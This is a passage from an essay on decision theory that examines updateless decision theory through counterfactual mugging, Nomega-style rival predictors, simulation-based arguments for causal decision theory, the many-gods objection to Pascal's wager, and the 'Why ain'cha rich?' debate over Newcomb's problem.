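Anyone who follows UDT also has to decide which ex ante credences to use. Meacham mentions several options, including the first credences you ever had and the credences you ought to have if you had no evidence at all. The choice can change whether UDT recommends paying. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, with an even digit counting as tails, and the digit is in fact even. If your starting credences give each result a probability of ½, the policy of paying is worth $4,950. If they include certainty about every truth of arithmetic,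 they rule out an odd digit, and the same policy is worth −$100.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called Cousin_it independently thought of a symmetric version, which *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* describes. Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result and asks you for $100 whichever way it landed. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid after the *other* result. If Omega is never wrong, you have four possible policies:

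| Your policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay either way | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

UDT recommends paying whichever way the coin lands, which always leaves you with $9,900. CDT recommends refusing after either result, because paying costs $100 and has no effect on what Omega predicted. A causal decision theorist therefore always ends up with nothing.

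This case looks like a powerful argument for UDT. People who never pay can't blame bad luck with the coin, because always paying leaves you better off however it lands. Leong argued that the case shows we should evaluate policies instead of individual acts, and that paying in the original game then seems natural too.

In the symmetric game, however, you can have a good reason to pay without caring about the world in which the coin landed differently. Suppose it landed heads. Whether you get $10,000 in the actual world depends on Omega's prediction of what you would have done after tails, and your choice now is evidence about that. If paying raises the probability of a favourable prediction by d, then under EDT, paying is worth 10,000d − 100 dollars more than refusing. EDT therefore recommends paying if d is above 1 per cent, which it probably is, since most people would expect to treat heads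 and tails alike. In the original game, EDT recommends refusing, because you can't get the $10,000 whatever you do.

Having Omega ask for $200 after tails might break this connection by making the two choices less alike. But it would have to weaken the connection a great deal, because even a slight correlation is enough for EDT to recommend paying. If you were *certain* that your two choices were unrelated, EDT would recommend refusing both times, and you would end up with nothing. Judging by your present information would then leave you worse off however the coin landed. This doesn't carry over to the original game, where people who refuse after tails are $100 better off than people who pay.

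Evaluating policies isn't enough to give you a reason to pay, either. If you know that the coin landed heads and judge the four policies by your present credences, the best policy is to pay only after tails, which is worth $10,000 and requires you to refuse now. You have reason to pay either way only if your choices after heads and after tails are correlated, or if you go back to the probabilities from before the toss. The original game was supposed to help us decide whether you should go back to them.

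In the refined version, which has higher stakes, Omega asks for $1 and does $1 million of damage to you if it predicted that you would have refused after the other result. It seals the prediction in an envelope before speaking to you and opens it after you choose. One commenter would refuse because the other result never happened, so nobody exists there to care about. However, the damage happens to the actual person who refuses. Another commenter asks what this adds for causal decision theorists who already know they lose to predictors. It probably adds little, since the envelope works much like Newcomb's opaque box.

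The post also quotes Scott Garrabrant, who draws a more radical conclusion. He thinks the standard arguments for maximising expected utility assume that once you observe something, you stop caring about the worlds where you would have observed something else. If that assumption is mistaken, expected utility theory is too. The symmetric game doesn't establish this, because the money you will actually receive is enough to explain why paying is a good idea there.

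### The calculator bet

Paul Christiano gives a different argument against updating, for people who follow EDT and care about others like themselves. Suppose you are 50 per cent confident of a mathematical statement, X, and a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time tells you that X is true. Someone offers you a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. You should now be 99 per cent confident of X, so the bet's expected value is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01, and you should refuse it.

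Now suppose the universe is so large that it contains many copies of you, all facing the same decision with their own calculators, and that you care about their total winnings. For every 100 copies, 99 see the answer "true" if X is true, but only one sees it if X is false. Your choice is evidence about what all the copies who saw "true" will do. An evidential decision theorist who first updates on the calculator's answer and then adds up the winnings gets:

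0.99 × 99 × $1 − 0.01 × 1 × $1,000 = $88.01

She accepts, and would accept odds of up to 9,801 to 1, as if she were 99.99 per cent confident of X. She has counted the calculator's answer twice, once when she raised her credence to 99 per cent and again when she worked out that 99 times as many copies would be betting if X were true.

| | Odds on X at which you break even | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
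| One bettor, after updating | 99 to 1 | −$9.01 |
| 100 copies, after updating | 9,801 to 1 | $88.01 |
| 100 copies, without updating | 99 to 1 | −$450.50 |

In the bottom row, she keeps her original credence of ½ and multiplies each payoff by the number of bettors: ½ × 99 × $1 − ½ × 1 × $1,000 = −$450.50. This gives the right odds. Christiano concludes that EDT shouldn't start from updated credences. Updating describes part of the calculation that EDT already performs, so someone who updates first does that part twice.

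In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Beauty also counts her evidence twice when she bets in the white room. She would refuse that bet if she kept her credences from Sunday.

Double counting can have even stranger results. Suppose you have $10 for charity and could spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning $100. You plan to make 1,000 copies of yourself, in your present state of mind, if the ticket wins. On one popular view, you should favour possibilities in which more people have your experiences. Your credence that the ticket wins is then 10.01 / (10.01 + 0.99), or 91 per cent, so the ticket seems worth $91 to the charity, compared with $1 if you don't update.

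Some people think Christiano's bettor has left out some of her copies. If the copies who see "false" bet against X at the same odds, then 99 copies win $1 and one loses $1,000 whether or not X is true. Together they lose $901, so she refuses even if she updates. This reasoning depends on treating their choices as tied to hers, and the problem returns if we offer the bet only to people whose calculators say "true".

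DiGiovanni objects that the argument makes our beliefs depend on things that have nothing to do with the truth. The double counting happens only if you follow EDT and care about your copies. It would be odd if someone had to stop updating because she became less selfish. He also thinks that we have reasons for our beliefs besides the bets they lead us to accept, and that people who foresee a sure loss can commit to avoiding it.

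This is a good objection to changing your beliefs to suit your values, but Christiano's rule doesn't require that. A selfish bettor who doesn't update also arrives at odds of 99 to 1, because she is 99 times as likely to see "true" if X is true as if X is false. The real problem with the rule is that a bettor who never updates also seems committed to paying Omega after tails. Christiano treats this as partly a question of whether you care about versions of yourself who saw something different. We can't settle that with the calculator bet, because the selfish bettor counts only the winnings of copies who saw what she saw.

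### Wondering whether you are the simulation

A causal decision theorist may be able to follow the policy that is best ex ante without giving up updating, by using Neal's point that she might be the predictor's simulation. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1 million in the box if she is the simulation, and costs $1,000 if she is real. If she gives each possibility a credence of ½ and cares about what the real person gets, the causal expected value of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

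To apply this to Omega's request for $100, suppose Omega runs a simulation only after heads, because only then does it need a prediction. A person who hears that the coin landed tails may be real, and the coin did land tails, or she may be a simulation, and it landed heads. If she thinks these are equally likely, CDT values paying at ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, the same as its value before the toss. But this changes the problem, because she no longer knows that the toss is lost. Omega also tells the simulation something false, although Nesov stipulated that it was completely honest.

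In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine how widely this approach applies. For any problem in which other parts of the world depend on your policy, they look for reasonable beliefs about who you might be that would lead CDT to the ex ante best policy.

A predictor doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. It could be right 75 per cent of the time by tossing a coin, deciding at random whether to fill the box after heads, and simulating you after tails. Before the toss, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. A thirder gives equal credence to being the real person after heads, the real person after tails and the simulation. Under CDT, one-boxing is then worth ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000, or about $332,667, more than two-boxing is.

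More complicated cases need more simulations. Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but Theodora takes a drug that causes forgetting and has to choose twice. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 units if both cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if only Theodora cooperates and 0 if only Dorothea does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks that Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

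1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and copied the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations and one real Dorothea, and give herself a 1/7 chance of being real.

Cooper and colleagues prove that such a model can be exact only when the dependence on your policy is a certain type of polynomial. If the dependence is merely continuous, so that small policy changes never cause sudden jumps, models with more and more simulations can approximate it. If it is also differentiable, Cooper and colleagues can assign suitable beliefs directly, without supposing that anyone runs a simulation. The ex ante best policy is always ratifiable under CDT in the exact and differentiable cases. In the merely continuous case, some series of ratifiable policies approaches it.

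Bad policies can be ratifiable too. Dorothea has three ratifiable policies: defecting for certain, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 or about 0.88. The last is the best policy ex ante, but the second is the worst. The simulation argument therefore allows CDT to recommend the best policy but gives Dorothea no reason to choose it over the other two.

It also fails for some predictors who react abruptly to small changes in your policy. For example, a predictor might reward you only if you are certain to one-box, and treat a 99.9 per cent chance like no chance at all. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with an abrupt predictor, no reasonable beliefs about who you are make the best policy ratifiable. They count beliefs as reasonable if you always give some credence to being an exact copy of yourself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't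 arise. Their positive results also assume that the people or simulations who depend on your policy randomise independently each time they choose.

Another difficulty is that you have to think you might be any of the beings whose choices depend on yours. Cooper and colleagues note that even giving twins differently coloured shoes can cause trouble, since each can then tell which one she is. Similarly, if someone is sure that she is the real person and that the coin really landed tails, CDT still tells her to keep the $100. Cooper and colleagues suggest she should perhaps identify with Omega's prediction even if it isn't a simulation, because it behaves just as she does. Many causal decision theorists would probably find it easier to refuse to pay Omega than to believe they might be one of its predictions.

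### Predictors as players

Newcomb's predictor forecasts what you will actually do, whereas the Omega that asks for $100 has to know what you would do in a situation that may never arise. People often make forecasts like this in games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. A proposer who expects you to reject a low offer will make you a better one. If you get a low offer anyway, rejecting it costs you money, but being known to reject low offers may still have been worthwhile.

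On this view, a predictor who acts on what you would do is another player. The philosopher Brian Weatherson draws a decision problem with a coin toss and a predictor as a game tree in which the predictor makes moves and receives payoffs. Treating the predictor as a player helps explain why UDT sometimes recommends an act that looks terrible when the time comes, because good strategies in games often accept a loss in one situation in return for gains in others.

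Blackmail is a clear example. Suppose Omega can release embarrassing information about you, which would be as bad for you as losing $1,000, unless you pay it $100. Making the threat is slightly costly, so Omega threatens only people it expects to pay, and it always carries out its threats. If it is wrong about 5 per cent of people, the two policies have these values:

Pay if threatened: 0.95 × (−$100) = −$95

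Refuse if threatened: 0.05 × (−$1,000) = −$50

UDT recommends refusing, but CDT and EDT recommend paying, because once you have received the threat, paying costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000. If Omega were wrong more than about 9 per cent of the time, UDT would also recommend paying.

The commitment post discusses a much more extreme case, adapted from one by William MacAskill. You must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a visible bomb, and if you take that box you will burn to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that you would take the right-hand box, and its predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left-hand box, because people with that policy almost always find it empty. MacAskill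 considers this a decisive objection to the theory.

Treating the predictor as a player makes the advice to take the bomb less mysterious, since someone who never gives in to blackmail also suffers when a blackmailer misjudges her. But the comparison doesn't show that taking the bomb is right. Game theorists have long disagreed about whether it is rational to honour a commitment when doing so no longer benefits you, and the person facing the bomb is in that position. One could reasonably say that her policy is the best one to have but that following it now would be a terrible choice.

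The comparison with blackmail also leaves out motive. A blackmailer wants money and has an obvious reason to avoid people who won't pay, but Nesov gives Omega no reason to reward people who would hand over $100. If we can add a player who rewards them anyway, we can just as easily add Nomega, who rewards people it expects to refuse. The $4,950 calculation leaves out how likely you were to meet either of them.

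## A rival predictor who pays those who refuse

A LessWrong user called Caspian describes Omega's rival, Nomega, in *The counterfactual anti-mugging*. Nomega turns up, explains Omega's game, and predicts what you would have done if you had never met Nomega and Omega had asked you for the $100. Nomega gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid. Nomega doesn't ask you for anything or offer you any choices.

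The $4,950 that UDT assigns to paying Omega leaves out this reward for refusing.

### Adding Nomega to the calculation

Suppose you initially think you will meet either Omega or Nomega, with a 50 per cent chance of each, and that both predict perfectly.

| | Prior probability | You would pay Omega | You would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
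| Nomega | 0.50 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Value of the policy | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

On these figures UDT recommends refusing.

More realistically, you probably won't meet either of them. Let o be your prior probability of meeting Omega and n your prior probability of meeting Nomega. Then:

Policy of paying: 4,950 × o dollars

Policy of refusing: 10,000 × n dollars

Paying is better only if n is less than 0.495 × o. Only the ratio matters, so if you give Omega one chance in a trillion, a Nomega half as probable is still enough to reverse UDT's advice. The threshold also depends on how much Nomega pays:

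| Nomega's payment | UDT refuses Omega if n is more than |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4.95 × o |
| $4,950 | o |
| $10,000 | 0.495 × o |
| $1 million | 0.00495 × o |

### Why meeting Omega doesn't settle the matter

When Omega is standing in front of you, it is tempting to forget about Nomega. You know which of them you have met. But you also know that the coin landed tails, and UDT is supposed to recommend paying anyway. With equal prior probabilities for Omega and Nomega, the values are:

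| What you take into account | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing you have observed | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| That you met Omega, but not how the coin landed | $4,950 | $0 |
| That you met Omega and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 |

Paying wins only in the middle row, where you update on having met Omega but ignore the coin. A participant in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* presents this as a dilemma. If you update on having met Omega, why not update on the coin too? If you don't update, you should follow the policy that was best by the prior you had before you learned anything about the world.

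UDT often behaves as if it had updated, such as when you can see how an ordinary coin landed before betting. The case with Nomega is different because Nomega's payment depends on what you would do when Omega asks. Your answer to Omega therefore affects both cases, and UDT has to count both.

CDT and EDT recommend refusing however probable Nomega is compared with Omega, because both evaluate the choice using what you know when Omega asks for the money. If Nomega turns up instead, people who follow either theory have nothing to decide and collect $10,000.

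Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, replied to Caspian that he would get the money only if Nomega asked what he would do *knowing about* Nomega. This is a reasonable answer for someone who had never thought of Nomega. But if Nomega is in your prior, UDT already takes it into account when Omega arrives, even if you have never met Nomega.

### A box with a known chance of Nomega

In Caspian's second scenario, you have a magic box with a number p written on it. When you open it, Nomega comes out with probability p. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses a fair coin and plays the usual game. You can commit to a policy before opening the box.

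Commit to paying: (1 − p) × $4,950

Commit to refusing: p × $10,000

Paying is better if p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.331. One participant first assumed that your answer to Omega matters only in worlds where Omega exists. The participant then realised that it also matters when somebody else predicts it and, using payoffs of 10 and −1, got a threshold of 9/29, or about 0.310.

CDT and EDT would recommend the same commitment if both predictors took it into account. But if you open the box without committing and Omega asks you to pay, CDT and EDT recommend refusing for every value of p, while UDT still recommends paying if p is below 99/299.

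The puzzle of Omega and Omicron also depended on how likely you were to meet each possible bettor, and there too someone had to supply the probabilities. We have no way to look up the prior probability of Nomega. Caspian seems to conclude that the best commitment depends on whom you expect to meet. One person in the discussion expects to meet neither Omega nor Nomega and so isn't committing either way. That is sensible for most people, but if Omega does appear, a follower of UDT must either pay or refuse, and expecting to meet neither doesn't help her choose.

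### An argument that proves too much

Many people feel that Nomega is a cheat. One commenter invents MetaOmega, who gives you $10,000 if and only if Nomega wouldn't have given you anything, and another being who kills your family unless you are an "Alphabetic Decision Theorist". The commenter thinks the Nomega problem "has the ring of Just Cheating", but admits having no formal way to tell legitimate decision problems from illegitimate ones.

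The same argument applies to Newcomb's problem. With a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, a policy of one-boxing is worth $799,000 more than a policy of two-boxing. But there might also be a being who gives $1 million to everyone who would two-box if they faced Newcomb's predictor. If this being's prior probability is more than 79.9 per cent of the predictor's, UDT recommends two-boxing. You could reverse any of UDT's recommendations by imagining a suitable being.

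This is a good reason to leave such beings out of textbook problems, but it doesn't show that they are irrelevant to UDT. The recommendations of CDT and EDT in Newcomb's problem don't depend on somebody you know you haven't met. Invented rivals cause trouble for UDT because it gives weight to possibilities you have since ruled out. So if the argument proves too much, UDT could be at fault.

A defender of the Nomega argument could try to limit it to Omega's game. In Newcomb's problem, you can ignore gods you have never seen, because worrying about them would be a gamble on their existence. Before Omega appears, committing to pay is also a gamble on a god you have never seen, so perhaps you should ignore that god too and not commit. But UDT doesn't treat refusing as a default. It compares the expected values of committing and refusing, and if you ignored every unseen god, both would be zero.

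### Do the rivals cancel out?

Another reply is that for every Nomega there could be a "Yes-mega" who rewards people who would pay Omega. If the two are equally probable and pay the same amount, they cancel out. We can pair off all the other strange predictors in the same way, so only Omega's $4,950 affects the decision.

We can also describe an opposite of Omega. After tails, it asks for $100 just as Omega does, but after heads, it gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay. If it states its rule, it causes no difficulty, because you can plan to refuse it and still pay Omega. If it pretends to be Omega, you have to give both the same answer. People who would pay then average $4,950 from Omega and −$50 from the impostor, while people who would refuse average $0 and $5,000. If Omega and the impostor are equally probable, refusing is slightly better.

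Supporters of the cancelling argument exclude the impostor because we are told that Omega is honest. This is fair within the thought experiment, but someone who really met Omega would have to learn that it was honest, and UDT doesn't let her revise her prior when she does.

The cancelling also has to be extremely exact. Suppose the prior probability of meeting Omega is one in a trillion, which makes paying worth about half a millionth of a cent. Suppose also a one-in-a-million chance of meeting some other being who gives $10,000 either to those who would pay Omega or to those who would refuse. The chances of meeting these two kinds of being would have to match to within about one part in two million of their total, or the difference could outweigh Omega. It would be surprising if anyone's credences were that finely balanced.

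### Is Nomega too complicated to be probable?

A participant called Paul argues in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* that in reality you would use a broad prior, such as the universal prior, and would pay Omega because beings like Omega are more likely to exist than beings like Nomega. The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, gives higher probability to worlds that a short computer program can describe. Each extra bit in the description roughly halves a world's probability.

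A description of Nomega is longer than a description of Omega alone, because it has to include both Omega's game and the rule for rewarding people who would refuse to play. If Nomega pays $10,000, its description needs to be only slightly more than one bit longer for UDT to recommend paying Omega. If it were 100 bits longer, Nomega would have to pay more than about $6 × 10³³ to change UDT's recommendation.

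This seems to be the best reply to Nomega, because it gives a reason for favouring Omega that doesn't depend on having met Omega. But describing a Nomega who pays 10¹⁰⁰ dollars takes very few extra symbols, and the larger payment could easily outweigh the resulting loss of probability. We can then imagine a Yes-mega who pays just as much, which brings back the question of whether the rivals cancel out.

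The reply also works only against rivals defined in terms of Omega. A being that has never heard of Omega could still dislike people who ignore what they have learned.

### Fixing the problem first

Another participant in the same discussion argues that it hardly matters which of the two the universal prior favours. Thought experiments test particular features of decision theories, so if a prior gives too much weight to beings like Nomega, we should change the thought experiment to exclude them. On this view, UDT should take as given that Omega exists and the coin is fair, as the problem specifies, and it then recommends paying.

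This is the usual way to apply UDT, and it would be hard to discuss a theory without something like it. However, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* points out that turning a story into a prior is a substantial step. In Newcomb's problem, we can take the description at face value. In Omega's game, you learn at the start that the coin landed tails, so we have to construct a prior that puts the possibility of heads back. We could put Nomega back at the same time, and nothing in the story rules this out.

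The question is harder for someone who really meets Omega. Under UDT, even proof that Nomega doesn't exist wouldn't be enough reason to pay, just as proof that the coin landed tails isn't enough reason to refuse. Omega would have to convince her that Nomega had been improbable all along. A defender of UDT can therefore say that it recommends paying in the problem as philosophers usually set it up, but not that it recommends paying whenever someone like Omega appears.

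### UDT's dependence on its prior

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives an example in which the rival has no connection with Omega. Your prior includes a 50 per cent chance that you will end up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake and reward you if your policy matches what a theory that updates advises. Suppose their reward is worth L dollars and that, if you are on Earth, Omega is certain to play its game with you. Paying Omega is then worth ½ × $4,950 ex ante, and refusing is worth ½ × $L. If L is above 4,950, UDT tells you to refuse, even if you have spent your whole life on Earth and have never seen such a lizard.

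A narrow prior that excludes Lizard World would avoid this, but agents need broad priors to learn what kind of world they live in, and a broad prior includes many strange worlds. According to the post, this makes the claim that UDT solves problems like Omega's "somewhat imaginary", because a realistic agent would first have to learn that it faced the problem.

A commenter on the post asks whether UDT does any worse than other theories. An ordinary Bayesian, who does update, could start out confident that a God who never intervenes will reward her after death for not eating apples. She would then go without apples all her life.

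This shows that no theory can protect you from every bad prior. But the Bayesian keeps worrying about the apple-hating God because nothing she observes counts against him. If she had started out worried about Lizard World, she could have stopped as soon as she found she was on Earth. Under UDT, the lizards can still influence her after she has ruled them out.

In the post's other example, which has no rival, Omega returns a week after you first pay and asks for another $100 because of the *same* coin toss. It will return every week forever, and if the coin had landed heads, it would have brought you $10,000 for each week in which you would have paid. By your prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so UDT recommends paying every time. After a hundred weeks, you have given Omega $10,000, and you may feel foolish for spending so much on a possibility that the coin toss had ruled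 out before your first payment.

One proposal in the post, called Eventual Learning, is to keep using UDT but gradually update the prior on what you have observed. You might pay Omega for a while, but you would eventually accept that the coin landed tails and stop. This could also help with Nomega. If Omega visited regularly and tossed a new coin each time, you could update on living in a world with Omega before updating on the latest toss. That would put you in the middle row of the earlier table, where paying is worth $4,950. Eventual Learning wouldn't help in Nesov's original game, where you hear about Omega and the coin at the same time and never meet Omega again.

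Eventual Learning has a drawback, which an imaginary critic in the post points out. An agent who updates, however slowly, will abandon some plans that looked best at the start. She would therefore want to bind herself in advance, and part of UDT's appeal was that it seemed to make this unnecessary. The post's reply is that nobody has proved that UDT avoids the problem either, and that an agent who started with a broad and ignorant prior would have good reason to revise it.

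Another commenter explains that "open-minded updatelessness" originally meant revising your prior when you become aware of new possibilities or when you reflect on the principles for setting priors. On this version, you could add Nomega to your prior when you first hear about it, but meeting Omega wouldn't be a reason to remove Nomega. To keep Nomega's influence small, you would need a principle such as a preference for simple worlds.

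### Pascal's many gods

Nomega has a well-known precedent in the philosophy of religion. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that you should wager for God, because the reward will be infinite if God exists. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so it doesn't matter how unlikely you think God is. Denis Diderot replied with what is known as the many-gods objection, that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* explains that Pascal's table has one column for his God's existence and one for his non-existence, and that the second should be divided to make room for other gods. The $4,950 calculation is open to the same objection, since its only columns are Omega with heads and Omega with tails.

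Most rival gods aren't much like Nomega, because they still reward some kind of belief. The closest match, which Duncan discusses in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, is a "skeptic-favoring god" who saves people without religious beliefs and annihilates believers. The impostor who pretends to be Omega resembles Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Pascal's Wager*).

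If salvation is infinitely valuable, even a tiny chance of a skeptic-favoring god gives unbelief an infinite expected value too. Duncan thinks this makes the objection too easy. Suppose one ball will be drawn from a million, and you can choose between a ticket that wins on every ball but one and a ticket that wins only on that ball. If the prize is infinite, both tickets have the same expected value, but you should obviously take the first. Duncan therefore treats salvation as an extremely large finite good. Christian belief is then the better bet, for practical purposes, if and only if a Christian-favoring god is more likely than a skeptic-favoring one.

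Omega and Nomega pay finite sums, so their relative probabilities matter from the start. The threshold is 0.495 because Nomega pays about twice what a payer can expect from Omega. If Nomega paid $4,950, the threshold would be equal probability here too. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, point out that Pascal doesn't need an infinite reward to persuade everyone, since a large enough finite one would make up for even the smallest positive probability that anyone in his audience gives to God. Similarly, an Omega who paid enough could outweigh any particular Nomega, but someone could always describe a Nomega who pays more.

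Duncan concludes that we can't tell which god is more probable, so we can't use the wager to decide between them. Scripture provides some weak evidence for a Christian-favoring god, but it is slightly less implausible that a good god would reward people for respecting a lack of evidence, and both probabilities are too small to compare reliably. A follower of UDT may be in a similar position with Omega and Nomega, though she can appeal to simplicity. William Lycan and George Schlesinger defend Pascal this way, arguing that an absolutely perfect God is simpler than his rivals. The argument seems stronger against Nomega, whose definition refers to Omega, than against a rival god who can be described without mentioning Pascal's.

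Other defenders of Pascal exclude strange gods on the grounds that they aren't "genuine options". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* objects that nobody has clearly defined the term, and that it is hard to justify ignoring an unlikely possibility when the stakes are high. Philosophers can still exclude Nomega from a thought experiment, because they decide what an imaginary case contains. But Pascal was advising real people, and anyone who uses Omega's game to argue that real people should commit to paying also needs a reason to exclude Nomega.

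The comparison is weakest on evidence. The many-gods objection depends on Pascal's readers not having met any of the gods they were choosing between. If one of the gods appeared and proved who he was, anyone who updated on that could stop worrying about the others. Omega does appear, and you know it is honest, but under UDT you still have to consider how probable Nomega was before you met either.

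## Whether winning more money shows that a choice was rational

If a rich enough stranger like Nomega can make almost any policy profitable, it isn't obvious what we learn about a decision theory when its followers get richer than other people. One-boxers still treat their winnings as the main evidence that they are right.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Ahmed and Price put the one-boxers' argument in numbered steps, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out roughly like this:

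1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing returns more on average than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone who faces the problem to the option that foreseeably does worse.
5. It is therefore rational to take one box.

Two-boxers can accept the first four steps. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000, and a two-boxer would bet on those figures. The dispute is about whether the fifth step follows from the fourth.

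One-boxers' greater wealth would show that one-boxing is rational if the rational choice were always the one with the highest average return. But Wells points out that this average return is just the value that evidential decision theory (EDT) assigns to an act, so the premise assumes that EDT is correct. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they choose well.

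Wells answers this version with a parody called Bluecomb. An observer puts $1 million in your opaque box if you seem to have blue eyes, and leaves it empty otherwise. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The blue-eyed people get rich even though they tend to leave $1,000 behind, so their choices don't explain their wealth. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar if the predictor works by scanning brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have.

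The eye-colour parody isn't quite fair to one-boxers. You already know your eye colour, so your choice gives you no evidence about what is in the box, and even evidential decision theory recommends taking both. But you usually don't know what a brain scan would show, and your choice is evidence about that. A two-boxer will reply that the scan still happened yesterday, and that not knowing the result doesn't give you control over it.

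In 1978, Gibbard and Harper gave the standard reply to the argument. They said that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis adopted this reply in his 1981 paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, adding that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because no million was available by the time they chose.

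James Joyce makes the same point in a dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. Irene turned down $1,000, and a psychologist who expected this had already put $1 million in her account. Rachel took the $1,000 and got nothing else. She admits that she wishes she were the type who refuses, but says she wants Irene's options and does not endorse Irene's choice. The psychologist had put nothing in Rachel's account, so she would have gone home with nothing if she had refused the $1,000.

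Two-boxers can say they had no opportunity to win more. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* calls this the "opportunity defence" and argues that some philosophers can't use it. In a Frankfurt case, a person makes a choice without interference, but a bystander would step in if he were about to choose differently. People who use these cases typically say that the bystander deprives him of the opportunity to do otherwise. The paper argues that anyone who accepts this can't also use the opportunity defence, though two-boxers who reject that description of Frankfurt cases still can.

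### Could a predictor reward violations of EDT?

Lewis hoped that causal and evidential decision theorists could at least agree that a predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. He found that evidential decision theorists don't have to accept this.

Suppose the predictor announces a new policy. He will leave the million only for people he expects to make whichever choice EDT condemns. There are three possibilities:

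- If EDT condemns one-boxing, one-boxers will almost certainly find the million. EDT then values one-boxing at about $1,000,000 and two-boxing at about $1,000, so it recommends one-boxing.
- If EDT condemns two-boxing, two-boxers will almost certainly find the million. EDT then values two-boxing at about $1,001,000 and one-boxing at about nothing, so it recommends two-boxing.
- If EDT condemns neither, he never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then $1,000 better, so EDT condemns one-boxing after all.

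Each possibility contradicts itself, so he can't carry out the policy once he has announced it. He could reward people for violating EDT only if they didn't expect the reward, but two-boxers in Newcomb's problem know what to expect. Lewis regretfully concluded that the debate was a standoff.

His proof is about a prize for making a particular choice. It doesn't apply to Wells's case, where a fair coin toss determines what goes in the box before the predictor arrives, or to cases where someone pays people for the way they think.

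### Paying people for being irrational

Yudkowsky rejects the charge that Omega favours irrational people. He contrasts Omega with an imagined being who rewards only people who think of their options in English and choose the last one alphabetically. That being would reward a particular way of thinking, whereas Omega rewards anyone it expects to take one box, however they reach that decision. Yudkowsky concludes that if you envy someone only for their choice, you shouldn't call yourself more rational than them, since you could make that choice yourself. He also suggests starting with who ends up with the most money and working backwards to what counts as reasonable.

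In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell objects that this confuses a disposition worth having with an act worth doing. His example comes from Derek Parfit. Tom always carries out his threats, even when doing so harms him. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes, and Joe gives in. Joe then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, and Tom, who can see this, leaves him alone. One day, because of a mental glitch, Tom threatens him anyway. Joe ignores the threat and they both die. Chappell thinks it was sensible to take the pill but disastrous to ignore the last threat. He adds that Rachel doesn't envy Irene's choice. She would like to have had Irene's disposition when the psychologist made the prediction, and then taken the $1,000 as well.

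We can test both views by imagining a demon who pays people for being irrational. Chappell's demon scans your brain and tortures you if you are too rational. Suppose instead that it gives $1 million to everyone who reasons badly enough, and then lets everybody choose between $10 and $20. If the bad reasoners take the $10, they leave with $1,000,010 while the good reasoners leave with $20, but this doesn't make $10 the better choice.

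Working backwards from the richest people fails here. But Yudkowsky's principle about envy still holds, because the demon doesn't care which sum anyone takes, so a good reasoner who copied the bad reasoners' choice would only lose $10. A commenter on Chappell's post similarly replies that UDT and similar theories are meant for situations where the world responds to what you would do, not to why.

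But Rachel couldn't have got rich by copying Irene's choice either, because her account was already empty and refusing the $1,000 would have left her $1,000 poorer. A one-boxer will say that if Rachel had refused, the psychologist would have predicted it and the million would have been there, but a causal decision theorist denies this. Yudkowsky has a good reason to set the demon aside, but it doesn't show that Newcomb's predictor rewards choices in the relevant sense, which is that Rachel would have been richer if she had chosen differently.

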